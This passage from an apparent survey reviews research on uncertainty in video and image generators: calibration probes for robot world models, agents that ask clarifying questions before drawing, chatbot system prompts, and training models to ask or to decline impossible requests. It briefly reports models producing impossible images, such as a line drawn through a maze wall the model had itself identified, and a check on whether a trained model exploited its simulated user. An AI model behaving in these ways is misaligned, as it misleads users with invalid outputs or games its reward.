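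They also trained C3 on Bridge, which contains data from a different robot arm, and recorded 50 new runs in a toy kitchen under unfamiliar conditions. These included new background objects, coloured lighting, clutter, new objects to grasp, and towels or soft toys attached to the gripper. The average gap was 10.0 points and the largest 17.1, which the researchers describe as a very small drop in calibration. This is encouraging, but the theoretical guarantee covers only data like the training data, and all 50 runs used the same type of robot in one kitchen.

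A map needs more than good calibration to be useful. If 80% of all patches were accurate, a probe that output 80% for every patch would be perfectly calibrated but would locate no errors. The correlation between confidence and error therefore matters as much as calibration, and it was modest. On Bridge it was −0.373 for the fixed-threshold version and −0.172 for the flexible one, and on DROID it was −0.149. In a separate comparison, C3 reached −0.36, while the variance between repeated videos had a correlation of 0.42 with error. The signs differ because C3 measures confidence and variance measures uncertainty. Repeated sampling tracked errors slightly better, but C3 needs only one video.

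The examples show the map at its best. In one video, a green object appeared from nowhere in the gripper and changed shape, and the map marked it in red. It also marked the area hidden behind the robot's arm. C3 does not distinguish these cases, although they need different remedies. A second camera could show what is behind the arm, whereas the green object is a failure of the model.

Calibration can also depend on how the confidence maps are generated. When the researchers used diffusion forcing, which gives frames separate noise levels, the average gap rose to about 33 points and the probe's confidence estimates became far too low.

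### Recorded footage and creative prompts

C3 has a better standard of correctness than S-QUBED because the first frame and the robot's movements determine most of what happens next, and a camera recorded what happened. There is no such recording for a prompt like "a dragon landing on a castle". One could train a similar probe on captioned clips, but it would learn to predict whether each patch matches the particular clip that the caption describes. For "a cat doing something", it would correctly give almost every patch a low probability of matching, so its estimates would be well calibrated but wouldn't help the user.

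A patch-level map makes more sense for a product that restores real footage. Developers could blur sharp recordings, have the model restore them, and train the probe against the originals. The product could then blur or outline an uncertain face or number plate, cut the clip where the uncertainty spreads, or show the unenhanced frame beside the restored one. Like the error ranges for restored photographs, the map would be reliable only for footage similar to the training data.

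The product would also need a rule for turning thousands of probabilities into a decision. Suppose a frame has 1,024 patches, with 10% confidence in the 20 that show an invented object and 95% in the rest. The average is still 93%, so a rule based on the average would let the object through. A rule based on the least confident patches would catch it, but might also flag detail that few viewers care about, such as the exact position of a ripple. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Consistency Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation*, found that their measure of uncertainty was highest where content changes quickly, as in flowing water and the moving shadows of leaves.

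### From measuring to stopping

S-QUBED returns scores after generating 100 videos, and C3 returns a map along with the finished clip. Neither method abstains, so someone has to decide what to do with the scores or the map.

Much of the follow-up work in 2026 uses confidence to improve training. In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapt C3's probe to another robot world model and use its maps to choose which recordings to train on next. Their probe separated the worst 5% of patches from the rest with an AUROC of 0.761, but located them much less precisely. The patches it marked as riskiest and the patches with the largest errors had an overlap of 0.130 (shared area divided by combined area). If both sets are the same size, only about 23% of the marked patches were among the worst. That is well above the 5% expected by chance and may be enough for choosing training data, but a product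 that blurred the marked patches would mostly blur patches that were not among the worst.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train robot control programs inside a world model and reduce the reward for generated video scored as less reliable. A network trained by comparing generated video with recorded footage gives each eight-frame chunk an unreliability score H between 0 and 1. They multiply the program's reward for that chunk by 1 − αH, where α sets the strength of the discount. If α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, the program receives 85% of the reward. In simulated tasks, this training raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the best competing method.

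*SC3-Eval*, by Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), goes further and stops generating. The same model can predict video from a robot's movements and movements from video. After each chunk, it works out from the generated frames which movements they show, â, and compares these with the movements the robot was told to make, a:

U = (1/l) Σ ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖

Here l is the number of movements in the chunk. If U exceeds a threshold, the system ends the video there. The check resembles PUNC, which recovers a description from a picture and compares it with the prompt, but a robot's commands are far more exact than a sentence. It also doesn't need a recording of the real outcome.

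Tseng and colleagues used the system to predict how well seven versions of a robot control program would clear a table. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.929 with early stopping and 0.871 without it. They caution that U is not a calibrated probability of error. U would probably miss a carrot that appears from nowhere if the arm moves as instructed.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, calls for world models with defined behaviour when confidence is low, such as predicting a shorter stretch, requesting more data, switching to a fallback program or stopping safely. It also warns that ordinary calibration can fail once a control program learns from the model, because learning steers the program toward situations where the model predicts success, including those where the prediction is wrong. The survey therefore recommends rechecking the confidence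 estimates each time the control program changes.

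## What users prefer: a picture now or a question first

Once a system has flagged a request as open, it can ask the user a question, or it can draw something at once and let the user correct it. A wrong picture does little harm if the next attempt fixes it, whereas answering a question takes the user some effort every time, even when any picture would have done.

Researchers have studied users' preferences by asking people whether questions would help, having people judge the resulting pictures, and logging how people respond to the questions. These methods can give different results, because someone may like the idea of questions and prefer the pictures they lead to, but still lose patience after several questions.

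### Belief graphs

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind built agents that question the user before drawing (*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, 2024). A language model first turns the prompt into a belief graph, which lists what the picture may contain and how those things relate. For a prompt requesting a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph includes the breakfast and the table, things the prompt doesn't mention, such as a fork, and general properties such as style and time of day.

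Each item has an importance score between 0 and 1 and a probability of appearing, such as 35% for the fork. Each attribute of an item also has an importance score, along with a list of possible values and their probabilities. In this example, the breakfast has a 9% chance of being American. Users can see and edit the graph.

The simplest agent multiplies importance by entropy, which is high when several values are about equally likely, and asks about whatever scores highest. Suppose four cuisines are equally likely. The entropy is then 2 bits, and if cuisine has an importance of 0.9, it scores 1.8. The fork has an entropy of 0.93 bits and an importance of 0.2, so it scores 0.19. The agent asks about the cuisine and offers the most likely answers as options. After the user replies, it rewrites the prompt and builds a new graph.

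These probabilities are the language model's estimates of what the user wants. They don't come from the image generator, so they can't show what it has never learned to draw. The importance scores also ignore differences between people, so the furniture seller and the teacher who both want a breakfast scene would get the same first question. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

Two other agents use a language model to choose each question. One gives the model the graph and the conversation so far. The other gives it the conversation without the graph, along with instructions to avoid repetition, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant and ask questions that are easy to answer.

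### Fifteen questions to a simulated user

To compare the agents, Hahn and colleagues had a language model play the user. The agent started from a short prompt and asked questions, which the language model answered using a detailed description of a target picture. After 15 rounds, Google's Imagen 3 generated a picture. The researchers scored it with VQAScore, which uses a model to estimate the probability that the picture matches the full description.

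Human raters also saw the target and ranked four pictures, one from each agent and one generated directly from the short prompt. The table covers COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and DesignBench, a set of 30 cartoons, artistic photographs and improbable scenes.

| How the system chose questions | VQAScore, COCO | VQAScore, DesignBench | Ranked first, COCO | Ranked first, DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
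| No questions | 0.30 | 0.35 | 17% | 8% |
| Importance times entropy | 0.58 | 0.68 | 20% | 11% |
| Language model with the graph | 0.66 | 0.86 | 23% | 27% |
| Language model without the graph | 0.78 | 0.95 | 29% | 54% |

The best agent didn't use the graph to choose its questions. The one that did relied too heavily on the importance scores, which were sometimes poor. The agent with the formula sometimes wasted questions, such as by asking whether the picture should contain a cake that the prompt had already mentioned. Explicitly estimating uncertainty did not lead to better questions here, although the graph may still be useful for the user to inspect and correct.

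Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in the abstract of the final version that their agents at least doubled the VQAScore. The best agent did so on COCO and DesignBench, but on a third collection, ImageInWords, it raised the score from 0.37 to 0.66, a factor of 1.8. Nearly all the scores were also close to 0 or 1. The DesignBench pictures drawn without questions averaged 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.48, which is possible only if nearly all of them scored that way. A doubled average therefore means that about twice as many pictures scored close to 1.

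The paper also reports that people preferred the agents' images in more than 80% of cases, across about 550 prompt-image pairs. This figure appears to count every case in which any of the three agents ranked first. Since three of the four pictures came from agents, random ranking would give 75%. The best agent's lead over the picture drawn without questions is clearer evidence. That lead was large on DesignBench and moderate on COCO.

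The raters had neither requested the pictures nor answered any questions. Their rankings show that 15 answers bring a picture closer to a known target, but not whether anyone would want to give that many.

### What people said they expected

Hahn and colleagues also surveyed 143 people who used image generators at least once a month. Of these, 83% said that having to try repeatedly frustrated them at least occasionally, and 55% said frequently or very frequently. The respondents also rated how likely three proposed features were to help. Two of the features were graphs that would show the objects in the planned picture and the relations between them.

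| Proposed feature | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Could help | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 3.5% | 5.6% | 31.5% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Graph of objects | 4.2% | 7.7% | 35.0% | 32.9% | 20.3% |
| Graph of relations | 7.0% | 7.0% | 37.1% | 28.7% | 20.3% |

The paper's headline figure is that over 90% expected clarifying questions to help. That includes the 31.5% who chose the middle answer, "could help"; without them, the figure is 59.5%. Similarly, 58% thought the questions could bring value to their work very soon or immediately.

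The abstract of the final version goes further, saying that at least 90% "found these agents and their belief graphs helpful". But only 88% and 86% of respondents rated the two graphs helpful, even if "could help" counts as a yes. The respondents were also rating proposed features, so it would be more accurate to say they expected the features to be helpful.

In a study of written documents, support for answering questions in principle was higher than preference for the documents that used the answers. *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024) describes how 65 people requested short texts, such as letters and emails, and answered three questions about each. They then compared a version that used their answers with one that did not, and the versions' positions on the screen did not reveal which was which. In the exit survey, 84% agreed that they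 would answer questions if this led to better results, a statement that is hard to disagree with because it assumes the benefit. In the comparison, 41 of 71 responses (58%) favoured the version that used the answers, and 25 favoured the other.

Participants could then revise either document, and in 36 cases they did. Before revision, 40 responses rated the version with answers as more useful and 22 the version without. After revision, the split among those who had revised was 13 for the version with answers and 12 for the version without. The numbers are small and come from people who chose to continue, but they suggest that correcting a first draft can achieve much of what asking questions does. This may be less true of pictures, since changing one object in a scene is usually harder than changing one sentence.

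### Questions made of pictures

To answer a question in words, users must be able to describe what they want. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, let them choose between pictures instead. In their example, a hiker types "an app icon for hiking". The system asks what the main element should be and shows icons with a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. It draws all of them with the same random seed and settings, so that they differ as little as possible in anything but the main element. The hiker clicks on one or chooses "Other" and types an answer. A panel lists the requirements so far, which the hiker can edit before asking for the finished picture.

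To choose a question, a language model first writes several complete descriptions of what the user might want, all consistent with the answers so far. The system then scores each feature v by

expected gain = α_v × H(v)

where α_v is the feature's importance and H(v) is the entropy of its values across the descriptions. Suppose that out of ten descriptions of the hiking icon, seven have a mountain, two have boots and one has a trail. The entropy is 1.16 bits. Three colour schemes that appear four, three and three times have an entropy of 1.57 bits. If the main element has an importance of 1 and colour 0.5, the scores are 1.16 and 0.79, so the system asks about the main element first, even though the colours are more uncertain.

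This formula is essentially the rule used by the simplest agent of Hahn and colleagues, but here it did slightly better than letting a language model choose questions freely. Wen and colleagues tested both methods with simulated users on 29 professional design tasks from IDEA-Bench. Average similarity to the reference pictures, measured with DINOv2, was 0.47 for the original prompts and 0.51 after a language model rewrote them without asking questions. It was 0.60 with freely chosen questions and 0.61 with the formula, so nearly all of the gain over rewriting alone came from asking questions, however they were chosen. For business cards, freely chosen questions did better than the formula.

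They also tested their system on DesignBench, where it raised the VQAScore only from 0.891 to 0.904. Hahn and colleagues had reported a rise from 0.35 to 0.95 on the same 30 scenes. The two teams used different image generators and set up the score differently, so neither result reliably indicates how much better the pictures would look to a person.

### People with ideas of their own

Wen and colleagues then recruited 128 people online and assigned each a type of design, such as a poster, a logo or a dream interior, for which they came up with their own idea. Half used the visual questions, and half wrote and rewrote prompts in the usual way. Both groups had up to 15 minutes and could stop once they were satisfied.

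Afterwards, participants rated how well the system had helped them get what they had in mind, on four scales from 1 to 7. Their total scores averaged 21.84 with questions and 18.23 without, which the paper reports as a 19.8% improvement. Totals can range from 4 to 28, so the difference is about 15% of the range. Participants who were asked questions also needed fewer rounds of image generation, averaging 4.88 against 8.06.

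That count excludes the pictures shown in the questions. The 64 people in the question group gave 676 answers, or about 10.6 each. If each question showed four pictures, participants saw more than 40 extra images each on average. Users had less rewriting to do, but the system probably generated more pictures in total, and some participants found it slow.

The two groups did not differ significantly in mental demand, frustration or any of the other four areas of a standard workload questionnaire. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a moderate difference, so they could have missed a small extra burden.

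Questions may help beginners most. Among people who used image generators less than weekly, the average total was 21.86 with questions and 17.56 without. Among more frequent users, it was 21.80 with questions and 19.73 without. The difference between these two gains was not statistically significant. If it is real, experienced users may gain less because they have already learned which details to mention.

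*CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, isolates the effect of questions by using the same image model, Google's Gemini 2.0, with and without them. Six people were given photographs of scenes such as a messy desk, with instructions such as "tidy the desk up". When Gemini edited the photograph straight away, the participants rated the result 1.40 out of 5 for matching their intention. When a chatbot first asked where things should go and passed the answers to Gemini, the rating was 2.97. Satisfaction with the interaction rose from 1.30 to 3.17. Six people is a very small sample and the models date from early 2025, but the size of the change suggests that asking first is worthwhile when the instruction is to rearrange someone's belongings.

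### Whether people keep answering

In Wen and colleagues' logs, participants answered questions by choosing one of the offered pictures 645 times and "Other" only 31 times. They asked for a finished image 367 times and added or changed a written requirement 156 times. They tended to answer several questions in a row early in a session and generate images more often later.

Participants rated only 53% of the questions as useful. Some wanted to skip questions or go back, and some found the sequences too long. Ten answers per person is still a lot of cooperation, but they were paid to complete a design task with a tool built around questions. Nobody in the study could choose between getting a picture immediately and answering questions first.

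The other evidence has the same problem. Tix's participants had to answer all three questions before they saw a document. In the 76-person study by Pranav M R and colleagues, people could stop answering at any time, but they were paid to reproduce a target picture and offered a bonus for doing it well.

A developer could test this more directly by placing a "draw now" button beside every question. The share of users who press it, and how soon, would show how much users value a question they are free to ignore. The developer would also have to check whether those who pressed it were happy with the picture, since they may have skipped a question that would have helped.

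### Explorers, investigators and refusals

Nearly all of these studies concern people who have a result in mind or have to choose one. Wen and colleagues say that their method suits tasks with a goal, and that people who want a surprise may do better with a tool that offers more variety.

However, having a goal and exploring can overlap. One participant told Wen and colleagues that "the question about lighting made me realize I cared about that". Discovering a preference this way is a benefit, but it complicates the ratings. If the questions help form a preference, a picture that follows the answers will naturally seem close to what the person wanted.

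None of the studies covers people who want to pass a picture on as fact, such as those who asked Grok to unmask the agent in Minneapolis. Questions might make matters worse for them. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions from text assistants, raises the possibility that people who have answered questions check the final response less carefully, because they may look for the option they chose and not go back over their other requirements. A user who has told an image generator that the man under the mask is about forty and clean-shaven may likewise recognise those details in the picture and trust the rest of the face. The study proposes interface cues that separate what the conversation has established from what remains unresolved. In a reconstructed face, such a cue could show that the user supplied the age and the generator made up the chin.

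There also seems to be no published study of how users react when an image generator declines because the input does not settle the picture or because the request is impossible. Dai and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of requests, a far smaller share than for Google's Nano Banana 2, but these rates do not show whether users would have been annoyed, relieved or prompted to try again.

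The nearest work, *Beyond Compliance* (2026), examines whether an AI could help creative writers by refusing them. The researchers instructed a text assistant to turn down every request, explain why and offer suggestions, in tones that ranged from formal to angry, humorous and encouraging. These refusals were a creative device, so reactions to them would be weak evidence of how someone would react if they asked for the third pond in a photo of one pond and were told there isn't one. A similar experiment on image editing could give users the same impossible request and compare their reactions to a bare refusal, an explanation, an offer of a different edit and an invented pond.

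Without such experiments, developers can count the requests a system wrongly declines but can only guess how much goodwill they lose with each one.

### What companies tell their products to do

Chatbots follow a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer adds before the user's first message. In October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison posted a copy of ChatGPT's system prompt (simonw, 2024). Its rules for DALL-E, the image tool at the time, include "DO NOT ask for permission to generate the image, just do it!" They also require the chatbot to turn the user's description into a very detailed prompt of about 100 words and to create only one image, even if the user requests more. The chatbot therefore had to fill in missing details itself and could not show several interpretations side by side.

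The rules make an exception for named private individuals. ChatGPT was to ask the user what such a person looks like, "since you don't know what they look like". ChatGPT doesn't know what "my dog" looks like either, but the list contains no corresponding rule for a picture of the user, a pet or a childhood kitchen.

xAI chose differently for Grok 3. According to leaked-system-prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), the chatbot was to "ask for confirmation" when a user seemed to want an image, instead of generating one directly. Willison quotes xAI as saying that it does not protect its system prompts, because users should be able to see them, although he notes that the company's published versions are not always up to date. A request for confirmation settles whether the user wants a picture but not what should be in it. Someone who wanted to see the face under a mask would simply say yes.

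In their advice to users, makers mostly leave it to the user to be specific. OpenAI's guide to image generation says that one to three clear sentences are usually enough and recommends stating the purpose, subject, setting and style. OpenAI's *How educators are using image generation* warns that without direction the style will default to photorealism and tells users to expect several attempts. Mistral, a French AI company, tells users of its assistant to say what they are looking for and promises that the product "handles the rest".

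In a small example of the opposite approach, the University of Florida's *Prompt Builder for Image Generation* instructs a language model to ask what the picture is for before it writes a prompt.

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's current image feature tells users to describe the picture they want, then select the part they want to change and describe the change. OpenAI has also published *imagegen*, a set of instructions for AI agents that generate images through its programming interface. If a result is not clearly relevant or breaks a constraint, *imagegen* tells the agent to try small changes to the prompt and "only ask a question if a missing detail blocks success".

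This rule would work well for the hiking icon, where the agent can look at the result and see whether it meets the request. It would not catch a mistake in the picture of the grandmother's kitchen. The picture would show a kitchen from 1960, as the prompt required, and the agent could not tell from it that a detail was missing.

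## Training a model to ask before it draws

A developer can train an assistant on the results of its questions instead of writing rules about when to ask. This requires a measure of how much each conversation helped. Pranav M R and colleagues built one for image generation by hiding parts of a detailed description and rewarding a model for uncovering them by questioning a simulated user. With real people, the trained model got closer to the target picture after fewer questions, but the training did not teach it when to stop asking.

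### What two questions are worth

Let h be the conversation so far, a a possible question, o the user's answer, y a picture and U(y) the user's score for that picture. The value of the question is

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

As in the earlier breakfast example, this is the best expected score after hearing the answer minus the best expected score now. E_o averages over the answers the user might give.

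Suppose the furniture seller would give the breakfast scene 8 points for the right table and 2 for the right food. The assistant estimates a 50% chance that the table is oak, 30% that it is pine and 20% that it is glass, and it considers four kinds of food equally likely.

| What the assistant does | Points for the table | Points for the food | Expected score | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
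| Draws at once | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 4.5 | |
| Asks about the table, then draws | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Asks about the food, then draws | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |

The food is more uncertain than the table (2 bits of entropy against about 1.5), but the question about the table is worth more because the seller cares more about the answer.

The assistant can use the same numbers to decide when to stop asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty from each question's value and has the assistant stop when no remaining question is worth more than its penalty. If interrupting the seller carries a penalty of 2 points, the assistant should ask about the table and then draw. If the penalty is 1 point, it should also ask about the food.

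Looking only one question ahead can undervalue a useful question. Suppose the assistant does not know whether the user is a furniture seller or a teacher who needs pictures of food. Asking "What is the picture for?" would not change its best guess, which is an oak table with one of the four foods either way, so the formula gives the question a value of zero. But the assistant would learn from the answer whether to ask about the table or the food next. This is one reason to reward whole conversations instead of single questions, as Pranav M R and colleagues do.

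### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

An assistant cannot look up a user's scores, so the researchers built practice cases in which the training program knows what the user wants:

1. They take a photograph with a long description written by a person, from a collection called DOCCI.
2. A language model splits the description into single details and writes a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
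3. A program hides between 1 and 15 of the details at random, choosing important ones more often.
4. A language model rewrites the rest as a request of one to three sentences.
5. The assistant, a small openly available language model called Qwen3-8B, reads the request and questions a simulated user. This user is another language model, which has the full description.
6. The assistant writes a complete description for an image generator.
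7. A judge, also a language model, runs the checks for the hidden details on that description. The reward is the share that pass.

In one test case, the request mentions a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole and two birds on a light pole. The eight hidden details include the horse and buggy on the sign, its black outline, a tree and the blue sky. If the assistant's final description contains six of the eight, the reward is 0.75. The judge reads only text, so the training needs no generated pictures. It also needs no recorded conversations with people, and the researchers used just 290 descriptions.

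The simulated user has to be slightly unhelpful. If it fully answered "What else do you want?", the assistant could get every hidden detail with one generic question. It is therefore instructed to answer only what the assistant asks and to reply to an open-ended question with "Ask me about one specific thing." If the description doesn't cover something the assistant asks about, the simulated user says it has no preference.

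The reward counts all hidden details equally, which fits the formula only loosely. The researchers also had a language model rate each detail's importance, giving the horse and buggy 0.9 and the tree 0.5. With those weights, leaving out the horse and buggy would cut the reward by 17% instead of 12.5%. Both ways of scoring ranked all 15 test conditions in the same order, so the choice made little difference to the results. Like the importance scores in belief graphs, the ratings don't depend on what the picture is for.

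### Credit for questions and credit for guesses

An assistant can recover some details without asking. Many outdoor photographs have a blue sky, so a model that always adds one will often be right. To avoid rewarding this habit, the researchers run 32 conversations about the same request and compare each reward r_j with the average of the group:

A_j = r_j − (r₁ + … + r₃₂) / 32

This difference is the group-centred advantage. Training makes the model's words in a conversation more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

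Suppose a smaller group of four conversations recovers 2, 2, 3 and 5 of the eight hidden details. The average is 3, so the advantages are −1/8, −1/8, 0 and +2/8. If the model also guesses the blue sky in all four, each reward and the average rise by 1/8, so a guess made in every conversation leaves the advantages unchanged.

A lucky guess made in only one conversation does earn credit. It raises that conversation's reward by 1/8 and the average by only 1/32, so three-quarters of the increase remains after the average is subtracted. Pranav M R and colleagues treat this luck as noise that evens out over many conversations. The results mostly support this, since one trained model was no better at guessing than the untrained one and another was only slightly better.

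The method applies one advantage to everything the assistant wrote in a conversation, so a wasted question gets the same credit as the question that revealed the horse and buggy.

### Results with simulated users

The researchers trained one version of the assistant with a patient user who answered every question, and another with an impatient user who could stop answering at any point. They tested both versions and the untrained model on 78 new descriptions. The table shows the average share of hidden details that each recovered. Some entries are calculated from differences that the study reports.

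| Test | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | 28.4% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Free to stop, patient user | 12.2% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Free to stop, impatient user | 12.7% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

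Asking questions raised the untrained model's recovery only a little, from 14.8% to 27.7%. After the model was trained with patient users, the same number of questions raised recovery from 13.6% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained model did no better than the untrained one, so nearly all of the improvement came from the conversation.

Some of the improvement came from asking for more in each question. When the number of questions was fixed, the trained models' questions were on average 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's. The researchers checked whether the model had learned to exploit the simulated user and found that only 1% of the details the simulated user revealed were unprompted. But 31% of the answers to the model trained with patient users contained two or more hidden details, although the instructions called for one at a time.

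In the tests where the models were free to stop, the trained models led the untrained one by 45 to 58 points. After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions, the lead fell to 6 to 17 points, and one of the four differences was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment may be too harsh, since asking a fuller question is partly a skill, but it shows how much of the gain was associated with longer conversations.

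### The study with 76 people

The researchers then ran a preregistered study, with their plan recorded in advance. Each of 76 people played six rounds, three with the untrained model and three with the one trained with patient users, for 456 rounds. In each round, participants saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point. A generator made one picture at the end. Participants earned $12 an hour and could get a $2 bonus for matching the photographs well.

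| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Gain in similarity between picture and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares a picture made from the participant's own prompt with one made after the questions. It shows how much closer the second came to the photograph, measured by the cosine similarity of the images' numerical representations. The trained model's gain was almost twice as large, a statistically significant difference.

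Both gains are small on a scale from −1 to 1. One reason may be that participants' prompts were already detailed, with a median of 74 words. Nobody rated the pictures, and Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher similarity score does not establish that a user would be more satisfied.

The trained model saved time only because people answered fewer questions. Each question added about 46 seconds to a round, so about two fewer would save about 97 seconds, close to the observed saving of 94. In rounds with the same number of questions, the trained model was 2 seconds slower, well within the margin of error. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer.

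The model asked a new question every turn and the participants decided when to stop, so the drop from 4.90 to 2.81 questions also does not show that the model had learned to ask fewer. The researchers suggest that participants stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. Participants may also have found the long questions tiring. The study did not measure mental effort, so it cannot separate these explanations.

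The study compared one small model with and without training. It did not include a larger model or the prompted agents of Hahn and colleagues, which chose their questions without this kind of training.

### Learning when to stop

During training, the assistant asked as many questions as there were hidden details, unless an impatient user stopped it early. The reward did not depend on the assistant's own decision to stop. A product could not set the number of questions this way, because nobody would know how many details were missing.

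In the tests where the model could choose when to stop, a separate prompt was used before each question to have it judge whether anything that could matter to the user was still unclear. It could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. Both trained models stopped before recovering everything they could, and their recovery was 7.2 to 13.3 points lower than when they asked a fixed number of questions.

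Whether the models asked too few questions depends on how much users mind answering them. With patient users, the model trained with patient users asked 1.86 fewer questions than in the fixed test and scored 8.3 points lower, a loss of about 4.5 points per skipped question. The model trained with impatient users asked 4.78 fewer and scored 13.3 points lower, or about 2.8 points per skipped question. A user who would rather lose 3% of the missing details than answer another question would have no reason to object to the second model asking less. But the reward did not account for the burden of answering, so the model cannot have learned to weigh it against the lost details.

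Every training request also had at least one hidden detail, so the assistant was never trained on a request that needed no question, such as "a dog" from someone who would accept any dog.

Training with impatient users might have been expected to help, because an assistant that may lose its user at any moment should ask the most valuable questions first. The researchers drew the number of questions p that the user would answer from

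Pr(p ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

where B is the maximum. With a maximum of eight questions, the user gives up after four or fewer about 35% of the time. Yet when the test users were impatient, this version recovered 65.9%, against 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. Equal rewards for all details may be part of the reason, since they give the assistant little incentive to ask about the horse and buggy before the tree.

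Work on text assistants offers several ways to teach stopping. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the costs into the reward:

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

The penalties α, for each question, and β, for answer length, vary between conversations and are stated in the prompt. A question is worth asking if it would raise the expected accuracy by more than α. One model can learn to ask when α is low, give several answers when β is low, and guess when both are high. For an image assistant, β could be the penalty for showing another picture.

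Penalizing each question does not guarantee that a model learns to stop asking at the right time. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests this with shopping conversations in which a customer's reference may fit several items. The model gains 1 point for naming the right item, loses 1 for naming the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. The researchers can calculate how many questions each case needs.

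Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 73.9% of the cases that needed at least one. After it learned to imitate ideal behaviour, it asked the right number of questions in 98% of cases. Further training with GRPO, a method that compares conversations within a group, brought no improvement. In one of five runs, it led the model to answer too early, after a single question, in 84% of the cases that needed more. The researchers had better results when they left the imitating model unchanged and trained a small add-on to choose between asking and answering. The add-on matched the imitating model's overall reward and more often stopped asking at the right point in cases that needed three questions.

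This task is easier than drawing in one important way, because the model receives a list of the items the customer could mean. If the list contains only one item, the model doesn't need to ask. An image generator asked for a breakfast scene has no such list.

Another approach limits the average number of questions. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained a coding model with a penalty that grows while the model asks more questions than the limit and shrinks while it asks fewer. With a limit of 0.75 questions per task, the model's programs passed about 75% of their tests, up from 69%, while its average number of questions fell from 0.86 to between 0.72 and 0.78. Some of the gain came from better programming. Raising the limit above one question brought no further improvement.

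Rajput and Vogelstein count every separate question in a message, so the model cannot get around the limit by combining several into one. Counting this way would also make the image study easier to interpret. That study counts "What specific details should be included for the buildings" as one question, although it covers several things.

A developer can also reward asking separately from the quality of the question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) add 0.3 to the reward when a model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtract 0.3 when it asks about a clear request or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. On their main test, their larger model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Without this part of the reward, it asked about far fewer of the ambiguous requests. The method requires someone to label each training request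 as ambiguous or clear, and for pictures the right label may depend on the user.

### A photograph to copy and a single attempt

The participants in the image study had the target photograph in front of them, so they could look up almost any answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about users who have not decided what the table should look like, or who want the assistant to decide. Pranav M R and colleagues accept this, but reply that a fixed target made the study practical and that people left out details even with the photograph in view. They call for experiments with users whose preferences change, who would accept some variation, or who want to leave certain choices to the assistant.

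The participants also could not correct the picture, which may have made questions more valuable than they would be in an ordinary product. Suppose the breakfast assistant can either ask about the table or draw first, and that a question counts as 2 points of inconvenience to the user and correcting a finished picture counts as 3. The assistant's guess of oak is right half the time, so drawing first averages 1.5 points and is the better choice, provided the correction changes only the table.

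*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for possible user corrections when calculating the value of asking a question. In tests on ambiguous text questions, an assistant that calculated the value of information asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers. Other methods did not make this adjustment, and reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when the researchers had them reason for longer.

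As a next step, Pranav M R and colleagues propose simulated users who keep answering while important details are missing and ask for the picture once the assistant knows enough. These would fit the human results better than users whose patience runs out on a fixed schedule, which cannot explain why people answered fewer questions from the better assistant. But the proposed users would still have a complete picture in mind. To prepare an assistant for the teacher who will accept any table, training would also need users who do not care about some of the missing details, and a penalty for asking about them.

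## Training a model to decline to draw

Asking the user a question helps only if some answer would let the model draw the picture. If a photograph shows one pond, no answer will let the model dry out the third. A model has to learn to decline such requests, and Shi and colleagues found that current models almost never do. Along with a benchmark, Draw-or-Decline, they developed a training method called VisTA (Visual Transformation and Abstention). A model trained with it declined 93.0% of such requests.

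### What counts as declining

Shi and colleagues define abstention as giving a written statement that the request cannot be met and producing no image. Without the statement, the user would not find out that they had miscounted the ponds. If the response included both an explanation and an image, the image could spread without the explanation, or another program could use it as a valid result. One model in the study identified a wall blocking the path through a maze and then drew a line through the wall.

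The text must conclude that no valid picture exists, but the reason it gives can be wrong. Saying "This might be difficult" or that the model cannot do the task does not count.

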